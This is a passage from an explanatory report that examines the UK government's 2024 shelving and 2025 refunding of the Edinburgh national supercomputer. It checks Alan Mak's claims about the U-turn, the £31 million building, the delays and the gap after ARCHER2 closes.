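Donelan's letter to UKRI is the most important missing document. If she only called the machine a priority, the letter supports Griffith's account of the government's intentions but not Mak's claim of full funding. If she gave sums for particular years, with the Treasury's agreement, Kyle was wrong to tell the Lords that no document confirmed the money.

UKRI's internal budget plans from before the July 2024 election would show whether it had reserved anything for Edinburgh, and which programmes it expected to cut. The approval records for the business case would show how far the proposal had got. UKRI's approval might not have been enough, because its largest projects can also need the consent of DSIT and the Treasury. The Treasury's letters to DSIT after the March 2023 Budget would show whether Kyle's claim that none of them committed money to the machine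 is true.

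## The June 2025 reversal, Mak's response and the cost of the delay

On 11 June 2025, ten months after the government shelved the exascale project, Reeves promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. Earlier that week Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had announced another £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold. The UK Government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* promised that the machine would "vastly exceed" ARCHER2, but did not call it exascale or mention the August 2024 decision. DSIT and UKRI had yet to decide its size.

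More detail came on 17 July in DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the strategy that Kyle had promised for the spring. DSIT planned to switch the Edinburgh machine on in 2027 and expected it to be fast enough for the world's top five as of July 2025. For the AIRR it set a target of 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, up from 21. (Those figures are for the less precise AI arithmetic, so they are not comparable with Edinburgh's.)

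### More money, and a different machine

| | Shelved in August 2024 | Announced in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | £800m | Up to £750m, including five years' running costs |
| AIRR | £500m over two years | £1bn by 2030 |
| Total | £1.3bn | Up to £1.75bn |

Labour's total was up to £450 million higher than the sum it had shelved, but covers a longer period. Hunt's £500 million for the AIRR came to £250 million a year. Labour's £1 billion averages about £200 million a year over five years, and DSIT expected spending to build up gradually and pass £300 million in 2029.

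The £750 million for Edinburgh pays for electricity, staff and the last parts of the data centre as well as the computer, although many suppliers first assumed that it was all for the computer, according to Parsons in *A new national supercomputer for Edinburgh*. The hardware may take little more than a third of it. In a July 2026 notice, UKRI (2026) listed the contract at £275 million, but told readers to disregard the details because it had changed its plans for buying the machine.

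The new project has the same site, operator and scientific purpose as the old one, and EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) repeats the earlier promise of a machine about 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2. The funding and design are new, however. The 2024 design had about 24,000 GPUs, whereas EPCC has so far promised only "thousands" of the latest processors. Even an exact count would be a poor comparison, because each new generation of GPUs is more powerful than the last.

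The new machine may also fall short of exascale. EPCC expects at least one exaflop/s, but the National Audit Office found in March 2026 that the machine would reach this only "in the best-case scenario". In June, Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, told the Public Accounts Committee that the machine would be in the world's top 50, but that he could not give a speed until UKRI had bought the hardware. DSIT's forecast of a top-five place did not guarantee an exaflop either, since only three machines in the TOP500 ranking had reached one by then.

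Labour's decision is therefore better described as funding a successor than as reinstating the Conservative project. The difference matters less to researchers, who needed a large replacement for ARCHER2 and are now due to get one.

### Mak's response

Two days after Reeves's announcement, Alan Mak (2025) called it "very good news for Britain's science community". He said the original decision would still do harm, because the machine would take two years to become operational and the delay would "punish our scientists". In his view, an exascale computer should have replaced ARCHER2 by the end of 2025. He also said the university had spent £31 million on a building for the exascale computer, which had been "sitting empty, a monument to Labour's tech failure". The headline on his website credited him with leading an "11-month campaign" for the U-turn.

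Mak's language became stronger in July. On 9 July he published a list of 12 Labour failures on science and technology, and the second was the supercomputer, "reinstated after a U-turn forced by the Conservatives". A week later, in a ConservativeHome article that gave the government four F grades, he wrote that the delay had "already caused irreparable harm to our research capabilities". He described the Conservative campaign as "relentless" and six months long. He also complained that Labour had still not published its computing strategy, which DSIT released the next day.

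Mak lost the science post on 22 July and appears to have made no prominent statement about the machine since.

### Who changed the government's mind?

An 11-month campaign would have begun in July 2024, before the government announced that it was shelving the project. Mak had held the post for seven months when Reeves reversed the decision, and he did not mention the supercomputer in his first article in the job. He began attacking the decision in the Commons in January 2025, so "six months" is much closer. If he meant the whole party's campaign, which Griffith started in August 2024, ten months would be right.

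The Conservatives were also not the only ones pressing the government over the supercomputer. Mathieson, the university's principal, was lobbying ministers within days of the decision. In October 2024 Robertson, the SNP minister, asked Reeves to pay for the machine in her first Budget, as The Edinburgh Reporter's *City centre MSP calls on Chancellor to fund university supercomputer in budget* (2024) reported. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP, pressed Kyle in January.

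Parsons, who was closer to the negotiations than Mak, wrote that the money followed "a year of lobbying and in-depth discussions" with DSIT, involving academics, industry leaders and large public research institutions. He thanked DSIT for its "support and advocacy". He had good reason to be polite because DSIT was funding his machine, but his account suggests that the department argued for Edinburgh inside government, as departments usually must to get money from the Treasury in a Spending Review.

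Ministers gave economic growth and scientific discovery as their reasons. In July 2025 Vallance, the science minister, presented both the £1 billion for the AIRR and the £750 million for Edinburgh as following from Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Parallel Parliament. The plan was about AI, so it explains the AIRR money better than Edinburgh's. Vallance's other reason, that ARCHER2 needed replacing, is more convincing, but it was equally true in August 2024, so it does not explain why the government changed its mind.

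Money and timing probably explain the reversal. Chapman told MPs that the commitment came with a spending review under the new government, after a tight budget had stopped the earlier proposal. Ministers had not ruled out a later machine when they shelved the first. By January 2025 Ian Murray, the Scottish secretary, was describing Edinburgh as "well placed" to build a system, according to insideHPC's *UK’s Edinburgh Supercomputer Project May Come Back to Life after ‘Pause’* (2025). In June, Reeves set budgets for the later years. The government could have made the same decisions without any pressure from Mak.

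Mak may still have had some effect. He questioned Kyle about the supercomputer in the Commons four weeks before the reversal, and The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn* quotes him. A Spending Review with nothing for Edinburgh would have been more embarrassing after that exchange. But Mak offered no evidence that the Conservatives "forced" the decision, and the people who negotiated it have given a different account.

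### The £31 million building

Mak had a respectable source for part of his claim about the building. In October 2023 the University of Edinburgh announced that it had built the £31 million wing "for the exascale supercomputer", and newspapers repeated this for the next two years.

EPCC (2026) explained in its spring newsletter that it built Computer Room 4 and the adjoining plant room in 2019 and 2020 to house the Edinburgh International Data Facility, a computing service for researchers and companies that work with large datasets. The room was ready in December 2020, more than two years before Hunt announced the exascale machine. EPCC does not give the room's cost, but it is almost certainly the £31 million wing, because both were part of the same regional investment deal and EPCC lists no later extension.

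It is harder to establish how full Room 4 was in June 2025. By 2024 EPCC had upgraded an older room to hold some of the data facility's equipment, which may have freed space in Room 4. But EPCC did not begin mothballing Room 4's plant until early 2026, after rearranging its services, which suggests the room was still in use when Mak called it empty. It may have been underused, and the bigger machine intended for it had certainly not arrived.

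Room 4 also had too little power and cooling for the computer that Labour has ordered. It could supply 6 megawatts (MW), and builders are now extending it to 30MW, including 24MW for the supercomputer, according to EPCC's autumn newsletter (2026). A smaller first phase might have fitted in the existing room, as Parsons said in 2023.

The university's most useful early purchase was probably a new 30MW grid connection, which it paid for when it built Room 4. The National Audit Office noted that such connections can take several years to install, and concluded that the new machine could start in 2027 only because Edinburgh already had one. Mak presented the university's spending as waste, but the grid connection has shortened the delay he was complaining about.

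### How much time did the decision cost?

Mak's date for the replacement, the end of 2025, was too early. The Conservative plan was only to start installing the first phase in 2025, and even that had become doubtful by April 2024, when the government was still sounding out suppliers. At the minimum speed given in the 2023 review, the first phase would have been about 12 times as fast as ARCHER2, not the "50 times" in Mak's statement.

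His forecast of a two-year wait, by contrast, has turned out to be too optimistic.

| Forecast made | By | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Compute Review | Full exascale system by 2026 |
| October 2023 | UKRI | First phase installed from 2025 |
| July 2025 | DSIT | New machine online in 2027 |
| November 2025 | EPCC | Deployed by mid-2027 |
| March 2026 | National Audit Office | Switched on in December 2027, open to researchers in early 2028 |
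| Autumn 2026 | EPCC | In service in the first quarter of 2028 |

Comparing when the two projects reached the same stage gives one measure of the lost time. On 29 April 2024 a Conservative minister told Parliament that the government was talking to possible suppliers. On 7 October 2025 UKRI (2025) invited suppliers to meetings about the new machine. The project had taken about 17 months to return to roughly the same point. Three of those months passed before the shelving, during the election and Labour's first weeks. Another ten passed between the shelving and the reversal, and four more after the reversal.

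EPCC's current timetable allows 27 to 30 months from those meetings to the start of service. At the same pace, the machine the Conservatives planned would have entered service between July and October 2026, just before ARCHER2 closed. This estimate is rough because the earlier talks with suppliers may have started before April 2024 and the two machines differ. But it supports Mak's general point that researchers could have had a new computer considerably sooner.

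The estimate depends on the Conservatives finding the money, though. If neither the Treasury nor UKRI had provided it, the machine would have stalled under either party. In that case, Labour's decision in August 2024 caused little delay, and the more useful criticism is that Reeves did not fund a replacement in her first Budget that October. Funding one then would have saved about seven months.

Most of the delay came before this dispute. Supercomputers often need replacing after about five years, so the need for a successor was foreseeable when ARCHER2 opened in November 2021. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late as the world's 22nd fastest computer. It would have ranked 13th had it been on time, and had fallen to 88th by the time of the National Audit Office's report. The auditors noted that reviews in 2021 and 2023 had both called for a published plan to replace existing systems, and that the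 government produced one only in July 2025. Labour can fairly claim to have published the plan, but the auditors concluded that DSIT and UKRI were too slow.

The project has also slipped since Labour funded it. In November 2025, EPCC (2025) reported that procurement had started and hoped to deploy the system by mid-2027. In its autumn 2026 newsletter, however, EPCC wrote that procurement had launched at the end of July 2026, "after a long period of development". UKRI had meanwhile dropped its planned public tender, saying that national security considerations exempted the contract from the usual rules. EPCC now expects to announce the winning supplier in early 2027. The building work is on schedule, and the contractor is due to finish in autumn 2027.

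This slippage has added at least six months to the wait. Mak could not have known about it in June 2025, and shelving the first project did not directly cause it.

### The gap after ARCHER2

The National Audit Office estimates that Britain will have no national supercomputer for at least 13 months after ARCHER2 closes in November 2026. On EPCC's latest dates, researchers will wait 13 to 16 months for the new service.

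UKRI could have made the gap shorter by keeping the old machine running. Parsons wrote in EPCC's autumn newsletter that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close it more than a year early. The auditors partly explain this by noting that suppliers become unwilling to support old systems. But this decision was separate from the one in August 2024, and Mak's criticism of Labour does not cover it.

Chapman told the Public Accounts Committee that there "should be no gap for the users", because UKRI had paid for other machines to take over the work. He said that from November these would together provide more computing capacity than ARCHER2 did. One of them, Mary Coombs at Daresbury in north-west England, has roughly ARCHER2's capacity on its own. UKRI is also spending £76 million on four smaller systems at Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London, according to Greenberg's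 *UKRI Invests £76M in Four New National Compute Resources*. British researchers can also apply to use JUPITER in Germany, because the UK has joined EuroHPC.

This is a reasonable answer for most users, but less reassuring for those running the largest simulations, which need thousands of processors working together in one machine. Cirrus, the Edinburgh system and the largest of the four, will have about 184,000 processor cores after its expansion, roughly a quarter as many as ARCHER2, though they are newer. Adding up the capacity of several computers overstates what any one simulation can use. Researchers also have to move their software and data, and some will have to do so again in 2028.

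The cost of the gap is hard to express in money. Holyrood's *Supercomputer is super-charging the economy, report finds* (March 2026) described an analysis for UKRI that credited ARCHER2 with more than £8 of benefit for every £1 invested. EPCC puts the total benefit at over £4.2 billion. The loss over 13 months should be far smaller than the roughly £900 million implied by spreading that total evenly over five years, because other machines will do much of the work and researchers can postpone some of the rest. UKRI also paid for ARCHER2, so it has an interest in a high figure.

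There is little evidence for Mak's claim of "irreparable harm". When he wrote the phrase in July 2025, ARCHER2 had 16 months left to run, so no user had yet lost access to it. Scientists had lost time on a more powerful machine that they might have had in 2026. Some of that loss could be permanent if foreign teams publish first or specialists leave the country, but Mak gave no examples. The University of Edinburgh's *University set to host £750m national supercomputer* mentions jobs that Scotland might have lost without the new machine, which suggests that the reversal came in time to save at least some of them.

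The wait has also brought some technical benefits. EPCC expects to buy a newer generation of processors than it could have bought in 2025, and researchers have had time to adapt many common programs to run on GPUs. Parsons has pointed out both advantages, but still called it "disappointing" that the UK had not moved more quickly.
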